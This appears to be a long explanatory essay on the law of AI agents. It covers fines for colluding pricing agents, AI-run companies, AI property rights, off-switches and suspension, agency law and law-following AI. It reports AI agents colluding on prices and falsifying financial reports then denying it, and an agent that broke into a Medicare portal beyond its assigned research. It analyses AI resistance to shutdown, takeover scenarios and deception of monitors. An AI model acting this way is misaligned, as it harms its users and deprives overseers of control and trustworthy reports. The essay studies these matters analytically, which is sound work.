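pS ≥ Δπ

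Here p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $1,000 and leads to a sanction half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $2,000 to deter it.

A program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and in rare cases a suspension. The researchers ran each version 90 times. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs without regulation, in 44.4% when the firms' instructions only prohibited it, and in 5.6% with sanctions. The written ban had little effect, and *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) suggests that instructions to respect copyright have the same weakness. It found that agents and humans broke copyright about equally often under neutral instructions, but that agents broke it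 substantially more often than humans when both were told to respect it.

Fines may not be the only reason collusion fell, because the sanctioned firms also received a notice each round about their status and how to recover it. The experiment also slightly eases the worry about identical managers, since two firms running on the same model colluded no more than firms running on different models. However, each copy's goal was its own firm's profit, so the experiment did not test copies with a shared goal.

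Fines had much less effect in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents that set prices. Two agents built on a small DeepSeek model competed while the same model, acting as a "warden", could fine them. On a profit scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is monopoly, the average fell only from 0.442 to 0.393, well within the margin of error. The fines were generally a few percent of total profit, so they may have been too small. A larger model might also have responded differently.

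In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment by other agents did not help either. Four players received 20 tokens each round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. When humans played, being able to punish one another raised final contributions by about 12 tokens, but AI agents contributed slightly less when they had that option. Some of the AI players punished the most conspicuous contributor, regardless of what had happened before. As with Anna and Betty, penalising the wrong player gives the player at fault no reason to change.

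In *Law in Silico* (2025), crime rates in a simulated society fell as the stated punishments grew harsher. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because the models were playing human citizens and may only have reproduced what people say about deterrence.

Agents may also avoid sanctions by going elsewhere. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents chose between an institution that punished free riders and one that did not. Models trained for reasoning chose the one without punishment and exploited it, while agents using OpenAI's older GPT-4o joined the one with punishment and cooperated. If AI managers could choose in the same way, compulsory registration and agreement between countries would matter a great deal.

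### When the threat is bankruptcy

Taking away an agent's resources is central to the A-corp, but the threat of losing them could make an agent behave worse. In *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, Pearson (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate".

Two experiments give this some support. *MemeEconomy* (2026) asked ten models to choose internet memes for an audience. When threatened with running out of resources, all ten chose the harmful option more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points, and leading models mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), models acting as a company's financial manager learned that they would be dismissed for repeated losses. The researchers found falsified reports, and three of the four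 models denied changing the figures even when confronted with evidence.

In both experiments the threat was for poor results, whereas a fine is for breaking a rule. An A-corp would face both fines that discourage fraud and the prospect of closure for low profits, which makes fraud more tempting. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested a similar combination in a simulated online marketplace by adding sellers' warrants, a form of guarantee, to a reputation system. With warrants, deception fell almost to zero when AI sellers faced higher platform fees or heavy debts, but in a price war they deceived buyers about as much as sellers with reputations alone. The competition that Arbel and colleagues count on to remove badly run companies could therefore push others into cheating.

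### Rich companies and patient AIs

Successful A-corps could create a different problem by coming to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that without A-corps, the profits of automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who lost their jobs. Humans would keep the vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

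Harari has also warned that corporate personhood would hand AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that personhood with registration, disclosed owners and revocable credentials would be a way to control them. They think Harari's objection applies to a bill that Argentina's government proposed in May 2026, which would make AI-run companies pay for harm without giving victims a reliable way to find them. Their answer depends on governments staying willing to use these controls, and a government that drew much of its tax revenue from A-corps would have a reason not to use them.

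An AI might also behave well only while it was weak, and an A-corp would give it a lawful way to gain strength. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp holds. This helps while the state can still enforce its orders, but a patient AI would presumably wait until the state no longer could. They add that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they trade under, though this is less reassuring if one model runs most of them. Finally, they argue that an AI with a steady lawful income would have less to gain from rebelling. Property would then also give an AI a reason to keep the peace even when nobody was strong enough to take the property away.

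## Property and contract rights as a way to keep peace with AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, make a broader case for AI property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, they conclude that humans would be safer if capable AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harmed them. Like the case for the A-corp, their argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious.

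Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that can anticipate what humans will do and whose goals differ at least partly from human goals (researchers call such an AI misaligned). It also has what they call moderate power, so it might escape or defeat human control but would run a real risk in trying. Humans can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one could win regardless of the law.

### The prisoner's dilemma

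The central idea comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of one. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, because neither suspect can do better by changing only their own choice.

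Salib and Goldstein think humans and a capable misaligned AI would face the same problem. Each side can "attack" or "ignore" the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. In the table, the first number in each cell is what the AI gets and the second is what humans get.

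| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 2,000 between them, although they would have had 6,000 if they had ignored each other. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters to the dilemma.

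Under present law an AI is its owner's property, which gives both the AI and its owner a reason to attack. Suppose a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a newer one would share 80%. The company gains by replacing the old AI and can legally delete it. The AI can't pay for its survival, since the company also owns whatever it earns, and if it resisted, the police and courts would take the company's side. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. It might also retaliate against anyone likely to help the company, even though the company would be the one to benefit from the shutdown.

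Punishment does not solve the problem either. An AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose, so the threat of a fine would not deter it. Salib and Goldstein argue that for punishment to work, the law must first give an AI something to lose.

The argument depends on the AI objecting to shutdown or retraining as strongly as the payoffs in the table imply. An AI whose main goal was to do what its owners wanted might lose very little by being retrained. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

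### Why a right not to be deleted falls short

The obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will needlessly delete or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein call this a wellbeing right because it resembles proposals from people who worry that AI systems may suffer. Even with this right, the owner could still make the AI work around the clock for human purposes.

In the model, the promise transfers value from humans to the AI. An AI that obeys while humans exploit it now gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans still prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. The result is peaceful, but oddly, kindness would endanger humans, because the AI could gain 5,000 by attacking them if they stopped exploiting it.

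Even this peace becomes impossible if a one-sided attack brings the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, because no transfer would then satisfy both sides. To keep the AI obedient, humans would have to give up more than 1,000, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, and it would attack.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. Humans give something up for everything the AI gains from a wellbeing right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right once honouring it became burdensome. If humans thought the AI was growing stronger, they would have a further reason to break the promise early, while they could still win.

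### How repeated trade changes the result

Buyers and sellers also face a small prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side's position is worth 1 without a trade and 3 with one. The buyer would do even better by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. If neither can trust the other, they do not trade. A court that makes the cheat pay compensation removes the temptation, so they trade and both gain.

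Humans and an AI could not use a contract to rule out war, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and then make another deal. At present, its owner could forbid the deal or take what the AI earned.

The AI would therefore need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right under tort law to claim compensation for wrongful harm, since otherwise a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it arrested. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants because nobody could recover a loan from one who had been imprisoned.

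Each trade adds only 3 to each side's total, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas an attack happens once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack. The payoffs then look like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

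With property and contract rights, attacking is no longer the AI's best choice regardless of what humans do. If humans trade, the AI does better by trading too, but if it expects them to attack, it should still attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but might each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Mutual trade and mutual attack are both stable. Salib and Goldstein expect rational players to choose trade because both sides gain much more from it. They would grant the rights before any AI was strong enough to attack, to show that humans meant to cooperate.

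If the AI trades and humans do not, it gets nothing. With 5,001 to gain from trade, as in the table, it should trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that humans will too. It needs to be more than 50% sure if there are 2,000 trades ahead, and only about 9% sure if there are 5,000. Peace therefore requires both sides to expect to keep trading for a long time.

Keeping peace through trade also requires both sides to value future trades almost as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their model and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the value of future trades falls very slowly. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth no more than 3,000, and a surprise attack is worth more. An AI that expected the next government to repeal its rights might discount the future far more steeply.

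Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence about people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Research on wars between countries is more divided. The review they cite found about two studies linking trade to peace for every one that found the opposite. These findings make the theory plausible, but they are weak evidence about how an AI would behave, because humans cannot copy themselves and usually still need one another after a war.

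### When the AI no longer needs humans

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein think humans can meet this condition without being better than AI at anything. They imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could complete her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing the return, even though Alice is faster at it.

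An AI could be in Alice's position if, for example, its only goal is to discover prime numbers and it is short of computer chips. It might pay humans to look after its servers, even though it could do the work better, because controlling repair robots would use chips it needs for finding primes. But if the AI is short of energy, humans become a burden, since they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", but they hope that a very capable AI would overcome the shortage, for instance by developing fusion reactors. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee good pay, and once robots become cheap, an AI might offer humans less than they need to live on.

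Trade also has to be more attractive than war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more. But suppose the AI is 90% likely to win a war that would destroy only 5%. The AI can expect 85.5% from fighting and humans 9.5%, so humans might have to accept about a tenth of the resources to keep the peace. An even stronger AI, which could win with almost no losses and had no use for human labour, would have no reason to settle.

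As with the A-corp, property might help an AI grow strong enough to reach that point. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. This reply depends entirely on the first table. If humans could have kept control of the AI without a fight, or learned to correct its goals, then giving it wealth would create a new danger. Even if conflict is coming, a delay could leave humans facing a stronger enemy.

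Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to AI systems' property and contract rights. An AI could lose its contracts and property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight or bought weapons. It might have to record how it used computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, since there might be no immediate damage to measure. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private.

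Humans would also need a way to deter an AI from going to war. One suggestion is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt humans. Another is an off-switch, which need not be perfectly reliable because even a moderate chance of being stopped would make an attack less attractive.

### Would rights get in the way of an off-switch?

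Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Harari, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark all voiced doubts in 2026 that an off-switch is compatible with AI rights. If AI systems had rights, the law might forbid people to switch off a dangerous one, or require a slow procedure first. An owner can stop a program at once, while the state needs legal grounds to detain a person. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who defends AI rights, accepts much of this concern. In *Debatable AI Persons*, he says that even partial legal protection would hamper shutdown, testing, confinement and involuntary modification.

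Alexander and Simon reply that the answer depends on which kind of person the AI is. A state creates companies and can dissolve them, so an AI that held its property and contracts through a company would have no fundamental right to continue existing. This removes the legal objection to switching off an A-corp's AI, but dissolving a company doesn't stop its software. Someone would still need access to the computers and the authority to turn them off.

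The difficult case is an AI that the law recognises as a natural person. Lawmakers could avoid it by never granting that status, so Alexander and Simon need a reason for considering it. One is that a powerful AI might cooperate only if it had rights that no government could revoke. Another is legal coherence, which means that the law's rules should make sense together and not contradict one another. This is the subject of *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, an earlier article they wrote with Frédéric Pinard.

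Most legal systems divide the world into persons and objects, and trace any harm an object causes back to a person. The article argues that this will become harder as AI systems grow more independent and more humanlike. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them an inheritance or set them free, none of which the law allows with an object. Courts in different countries might then improvise conflicting answers.

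The article argues that treating the AI as a company would not solve this, because the law creates a company but merely recognises a natural person. This recognition is called legal identity, and humans normally get it through a birth certificate. It brings rights that the state cannot revoke, including life, due process and freedom from slavery. The article tentatively concludes that legal identity may be the most coherent choice for some advanced future systems, while treating AI as an object was adequate for the systems of 2025. It expects hybrid arrangements to fail, and so disagrees with Leibo and colleagues, who would assemble a different bundle of rights and duties for each purpose.

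This argument is stronger as a prediction of awkward cases than as evidence that personhood would solve them. A legislature could restore coherence by declaring that nobody can marry a robot. Much of the pressure would come from people who already treated their robots as persons, and the law does not have to recognize every attachment. Coherence is also only one aim of the law, and legislators might accept some inconsistency to keep control of dangerous machines.

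### Suspending an AI without deleting it

If an AI became a natural person, Alexander and Simon think it would probably have a right to continued existence, comparable to a human's right to life. Deleting the AI would violate that right, but suspending it would not, as long as its weights and current state were preserved so that it could resume where it left off. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, and governments already restrict human liberty through quarantine, pre-trial detention and compulsory psychiatric care. A suspended AI might even lose less than a human prisoner, who experiences the detention and ages during it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which Alexander and Simon take as a sign that storage is affordable.

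Courts often resolve conflicts between rights with a proportionality test, under which the government must use the least restrictive measure that achieves a legitimate aim. If suspension is enough to protect people from a dangerous AI, deletion is excessive. In the United States, the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge* governs how much of a hearing somebody is entitled to. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. A short suspension does an AI little harm and is easy to reverse, while the government may be trying to prevent mass deaths. The test would probably allow the government to suspend the AI first and hold the hearing later.

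Under Alexander and Simon's procedure, a trusted AI without personhood monitors the others and suspends any that shows published warning signs. They suggest using Scientist AI, Bengio's design for a highly intelligent system with few goals of its own and little power to act. A board of humans and AI persons then decides whether to restart the suspended system. Since the system cannot speak for itself while it is off, a representative it chose in advance argues its case. The board's decision is temporary and open to appeal, and at each later review the government may have to justify keeping the AI suspended. The AI could be deleted only as a punishment after a trial, under the same standards as the death penalty.

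They also think this arrangement would make an AI less likely to resist, because it loses less by being switched off if it can expect to be restarted. Salib and Goldstein's objection to wellbeing rights applies less strongly here. Storing an AI costs humans much less than giving up the profits from its work, so they have less reason to break the promise. But storage alone offers little to an AI that cares about a goal. The AI that wants prime numbers finds none while it is off, and the more dangerous it seems, the less likely the board is to restart it. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that becomes permanent amounts to deletion. They suggest that the government might have to fund research each year into making suspended systems safe to release.

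The rules on who counts as a person also make the problem look easier than it is. Alexander and Simon would require an AI to be reliably moral and able to keep promises, so a system that nobody could align would probably not qualify, and the law would not protect it from being switched off. But an AI that was good at deception might pass the test, and the monitor would then have to catch it. The monitor would also have to predict harm. Alexander and Simon cite precedents such as no-fly lists and software that scores offenders' risk of reoffending, but they admit that these are controversial and that prediction may be the most disputed part of their plan.

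Storing a dangerous AI is itself risky, because somebody could steal the files and run them, or a board could release the system too soon. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that every AI the state suspended instead of deleting would still pose some risk.

Their procedure handles delay fairly well, because the AI is already off when its case begins. Delay could still occur before the shutdown if lawyers challenged the warning signs in court, or if an AI became dangerous in a way the signs did not cover. It would be a bigger problem for the other measures on Schwitzgebel's list. Developers now test and retrain their models whenever they choose. Alexander and Simon treat compulsory retraining as equivalent to psychiatric treatment and want courts to examine it very closely, so a company might stop a faulty AI within seconds but then have to wait months for permission to repair it.

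## Borrowing the law of employees and agents without granting personhood

Under present law an AI is property, so its owner can switch it off or retrain it without asking a court. Some scholars want to keep it that way and still borrow the rules of agency law, which apply when one person acts for another, as an employee, broker or lawyer does. A human agent must follow the lawful instructions of the person they act for (the principal), stay within the authority the principal has granted, and put the principal's interests first.

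American law does not currently extend these rules to software. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the subject, a computer program is "at present" an instrument of whoever uses it. Without challenging that rule, Kolt uses agency law in *Governing AI Agents* to identify what can go wrong when people delegate to AI and which of the usual remedies would still help.

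### A washing machine for under $600

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy her a good washing machine for less than $600, and it reports buying one for $580. She cannot easily tell whether it compared thirty machines or took the first it found, and she had no good way to judge beforehand how well it would shop. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agent has information the principal lacks and may not pursue quite the same ends, but it would be of little use if the principal had to check every step.

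Agency law deals with hidden information by making agents disclose what their principals would want to know. Kolt thinks this duty would be hard to apply to an AI, because researchers cannot yet reliably determine what information a model has or whether it reports that information accurately.

The woman's instruction also leaves out a lot, such as whether the $600 has to cover delivery and whether the agent can get a lower price by signing her up for a service contract. A human agent has to fill such gaps reasonably and sometimes ask. Developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, which should make them ask more often, but an agent that asked about everything would save her no time.

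According to Kolt, there is limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests. Even if they don't, loyalty is a problem because the companies that supply them have commercial interests. An agent might steer the woman towards a shop that pays its supplier, or use her private details for marketing. One company may even run both her agent and the shop's agent while they negotiate the price. A human can act for both sides if both agree, but a company with millions of users could hardly get informed consent from each of them. The law could instead require agents to disclose conflicts of interest, or presume disloyalty unless the agent can justify what it did.

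The agent may also pass part of the job to other agents, such as one that reads reviews. Human agents can normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the principal appears to consent. The same rule could apply to AI agents, but the woman would know even less about a subagent than about the agent she chose.

### Why pay and penalties carry over badly

An employer can motivate a salesperson with commission, but an AI shopping agent has no use for a share of the savings. If a developer built one that valued money, a shop could bribe it. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver, who argues that such programming would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. The point also counts against the A-corp, because the threat of losing the company's resources can deter its AI manager only if the manager wants them. Likewise, an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to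 resist shutdown.

Incentives also don't help an agent that lacks the necessary skill. A bonus would not stop an agent from ordering a machine too wide for the kitchen if it never thought to ask for measurements. Kolt thinks AI agents often fail in this way, whereas human agents more often fail through disloyalty. This difference is probably shrinking as AI systems improve. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had plenty of skill but went far beyond the research OpenAI had asked for.

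Supervision carries over better to AI agents. An AI agent can record everything it does. Its developers can read the reasoning it writes out as it works, and can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. But the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision, and somebody has to read the records. One person can check the purchase of a washing machine, but not the thousands of orders a retailer's agent might place in a day. Other AI agents could do the checking, but Kolt warns that they would be open to the same faults as the agents they watched. A failure could also do more damage once people relied on them.

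The woman can easily dismiss her agent by cutting off its access to her card, but a firm whose agent runs its whole supply chain may find stopping the agent too expensive. The experiments on deterrence suggest that some models respond to fines, but not reliably enough to make up for the missing incentives. Kolt therefore relies mainly on better records of what agents do and on liability for the people who design, operate and use them.

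Engineers can also build some of the limits into the software. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent and goals they should meet. They do not want courts to apply it to AI directly. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that describing them as stand-ins for humans helps people who want to claim that software is conscious.

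For the washing machine, a payment system could refuse any charge above $600, and the shop's system could check the agent's authority before accepting the order. Such checks could be built into the protocols, or shared technical rules, that agents use, but currently they mostly are not. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses two protocols, one that connects agents to tools and data and one that lets them communicate with each other. Neither was built to establish whether anybody had legally consented to a transaction or whose act it was.

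### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that programmers no longer need to translate laws into code one by one, as legal scholars once imagined they would, because AI systems can now read laws in ordinary language and reason about how they apply. A rule against misleading a seller, for example, is much harder to write in code than a spending limit. They would require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They prefer law to ethics as the standard because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

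An agent that is merely loyal will break the law whenever this helps its principal enough. O'Keefe and colleagues call such a system an "AI henchman". It might avoid a crime, but only because the crime could get its principal into trouble. By this definition, the manager of an A-corp is close to being a henchman, since Arbel and colleagues expect it to weigh the fine against its own goals. A law-following agent would refuse to break the law even if it was certain that nobody would find out.

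Under agency law, a human agent has no duty to carry out an unlawful order, and an employee who commits fraud on the boss's instructions is personally liable. The law thus assumes that every agent has an independent duty to obey the law, but AI agents currently have no such duty. O'Keefe and colleagues propose filling this gap by making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties they could breach but would not need rights. They argue by analogy that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

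A simpler approach would treat an AI as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe (2025) calls this the "fictive" approach in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* and sees its appeal, since it needs no new legal category. But judges would struggle to imagine a human who copied himself, dealt with hundreds of people at once and then erased his own memory. The comparison would also fail for any law written only for AI, because no human could break it.

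O'Keefe adds an argument about compensation. An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was a wrong by the employee. If the shopping agent lied to the seller to get a discount, the seller could use this rule against the woman only if the lie was a wrong by the agent, which requires the agent to have had a duty. Baeyaert, by contrast, would apply the same kind of liability while still treating software as a thing. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because O'Keefe accepts that courts could use the fiction here too, and a legislature could simply make the woman or the supplier pay.

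A government could enforce these duties by making developers, owners or users liable when an agent turned out to be a henchman, rather than by punishing the software. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is enough for the most dangerous uses, because breaches may be hard to detect, companies may be unable to pay damages, and legal immunities often protect the state and its officials. They would therefore require agents to pass a test of lawfulness before doing certain government jobs. The case for testing is strongest in government because officials who receive an illegal order may refuse it for fear of prison, and a government staffed by henchmen would lose that safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far to impose such tests on private firms, where licensing could restrict innovation and personal liberty. A deceptive agent might also pass the test and break the law later.

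Even if AI agents obeyed current law perfectly, they could still cause some harms. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of financial markets, where large numbers of agents could learn to get around rules designed to stop humans from manipulating prices. A legislature would have to write new rules for conduct that is harmful only when a million agents do it.

Whether a legal actor differs from a person depends partly on how personhood is defined. Under Kurki's definition, having duties can be enough to make someone a person, even without rights, as in the case of enslaved people. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the same precedent and reject it as a model. They also wonder whether a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents became economically and socially important. O'Keefe considers it an advantage that legislators could easily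 add rights later. Opponents of AI personhood would probably see that as the proposal's main danger.

### Liability without intent

Criminal law, copyright and the law of free speech often make liability depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, so these laws might let people escape liability by using AI. They propose applying objective standards, which measure conduct against a benchmark such as reasonable care, regardless of intent. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI would have to meet these standards, and the program itself would not be a responsible actor.

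This would help with the problem Hattie raised about the Medicare breach, because the question would be whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. The Australian proposal for a "failure to prevent" offence rests on the same idea. In copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company once it has met certain conditions. Courts would ask whether the company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, rather than whether each output infringed somebody's copyright. This would be cheaper than thousands of separate lawsuits, but an author whose work the AI copied anyway would get nothing.

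The defendant's mind still matters under objective standards, since courts often judge what was reasonable by what the defendant knew. O'Keefe and colleagues also think we can speak of an AI's intent without settling whether it has a mind. If an agent keeps trying to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its principal, it is hard to describe its behavior without saying that it intends to get the money. A court could infer this intent from the agent's instructions, the information it had and its written reasoning, much as courts already infer the intent of a company. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, similarly propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular rule. They conclude that attributing conduct in this way serves the practical purposes of personhood without its moral implications.

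Reasonable care is the better test for an accident, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. For fraud, the law needs to distinguish a deliberate lie from an honest error, and a court that looked only at the company's precautions could miss the difference.

### When there is nobody to give the orders

All of this assumes that an agent has a principal. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents an argument by Shruti Rajagopalan that starts from cases where it has none. Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years the law has granted personhood to non-human things, including Roman associations, Hindu idols, companies and rivers. In every case, this has relied on human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent reverses the arrangement, because it can act by itself but has no legal status and sometimes no identifiable human behind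 it.

Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines, among them agency law, negligence and strict liability, against different ways of deploying an AI agent. When nobody can identify the developer or the deployer, all five fail because there is no one to hold responsible. Personhood alone would not solve this, because it would give the court a defendant to name but no representative to answer the lawsuit, no assets to pay the claim and no means of stopping the agent. Rajagopalan thinks personhood is also unnecessary, since the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries already show how to tie a machine to a responsible human. Applied to AI, these rules would require registration, identification, verification, proof of ability to pay, records covering the agent's whole life, and a power to suspend it.

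This is a strong argument against bare personhood, but hardly anyone proposes that. Leibo and colleagues want registration and a compulsory reserve as well, and Arbel and colleagues want disclosed human owners. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the agent or a human should own the money. Rajagopalan's plan has the same weakness as theirs, since it depends on people registering their agents. An unregistered agent is harder to detect than an unregistered aircraft, because an aircraft is large and needs somewhere to land, while an agent needs only a computer.

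Using AI to manage a business may be harder to fit into the law without personhood. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that nothing should manage a business unless it can owe duties to the firm and its owners and answer for breaking them, so an AI manager would have to be capable of legal personhood. The owners could write its duties into a contract, keep the final say on certain matters and reserve the power to remove it. O'Keefe's legal actor would meet part of Rhee's requirement, since it could owe the duties. But a manager who breaches them normally has to compensate the firm, which an actor without property could not do.

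### An employee without a wage

At least one AI company already uses the comparison with employees to shape how its systems behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat a business that deploys it much like a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow reasonable instructions without being given a reason, as a new employee would, but should refuse instructions that are seriously unethical. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude is not paid and cannot quit as a human can. It uses the comparison to set a standard of conduct, and does not claim that Claude owes good work in return for a salary.

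A firm could also treat an AI agent as a possible insider threat, which requires less of the AI. A bank limits what its traders can do alone because any of them might be dishonest, and the limits work whether or not a particular trader cares about the job.

The employee comparison is weaker because much of what keeps employees honest is the risk of losing future wages, promotions and good references. An AI agent has no wage or career to lose, and any reputation it earns may not follow it to the next user. Withdrawing its access protects the firm from further harm, but the threat of losing access gives the agent no reason to behave better unless its developer has trained it to care about keeping the job.

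Copying makes the difference larger. When a firm dismisses a dishonest accountant, it removes the person whose judgment was at fault. If it withdraws one AI agent, thousands of copies with the same fault may still be working for other firms. The law bars people with certain convictions from sensitive posts, and an equivalent rule for AI would have to cover every copy of the model. Courts would then need a test for when two copies, or two slightly different versions, count as the same actor. O'Keefe lists this among the doctrines the law has yet to develop. The developer can at least correct the fault in all the copies at once, and it has the revenue and reputation that its agents lack.

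## The case that only humans should answer in law

Opponents of AI personhood think the law should pursue the company behind an AI agent, and not create a second defendant that could shield the company. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known version of this case in 2017, in response to the European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons.

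Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, since personhood is a fiction that lawmakers use when it suits their ends. They think the decision should depend on the purposes of a legal system, which they take to be furthering the material interests of the persons it recognises and enforcing sufficiently weighty moral rights and obligations. When equally weighty moral rights conflict, they would put humans first, which they admit is a mild form of speciesism.

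By this test, AI personhood must benefit people unless there is a moral duty to grant it, and they find no such duty. Scholars disagree about what would give a machine moral rights, and humans could in any case choose not to build a machine that had them. A supporter of AI rights might object that the test favours those who are already persons. That objection does little for those who want personhood as a means of control, because they too promise benefits to humans. Leibo and colleagues could accept the test and dispute only its result.

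### Rights that work and duties that don't

A legal right or duty can have no effect if there is no procedure for enforcing it. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, but nature can't go to court by itself, so the constitution lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011, private citizens used this power to stop a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed. Duties need a procedure too. The International Court of Justice advised in the late 1940s that the United Nations could bring legal claims. It took another half-century to confirm that the UN must also answer for its own breaches, and in 2017 Bryson, Diamantis and Grant still found no reliable way to sue an international organisation.

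They fear that AI persons would similarly be able to enforce their rights against humans who could not enforce their own in return. Progress in AI has probably made this more likely, because an AI that can draft its own legal claims can assert its rights more easily, while its debts remain as hard to collect as before.

Their main cautionary example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states used to try to corner the world tin market. The Council ran up debts that it could not pay after the price of tin collapsed, and its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the creditors because their contracts were with the Council, not the states. The Council was a new kind of legal person, and the judges found no precedent for holding its members liable for its debts. Two American scholars compared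 such rulings to lightning because courts so rarely make them, even against the owners of ordinary companies.

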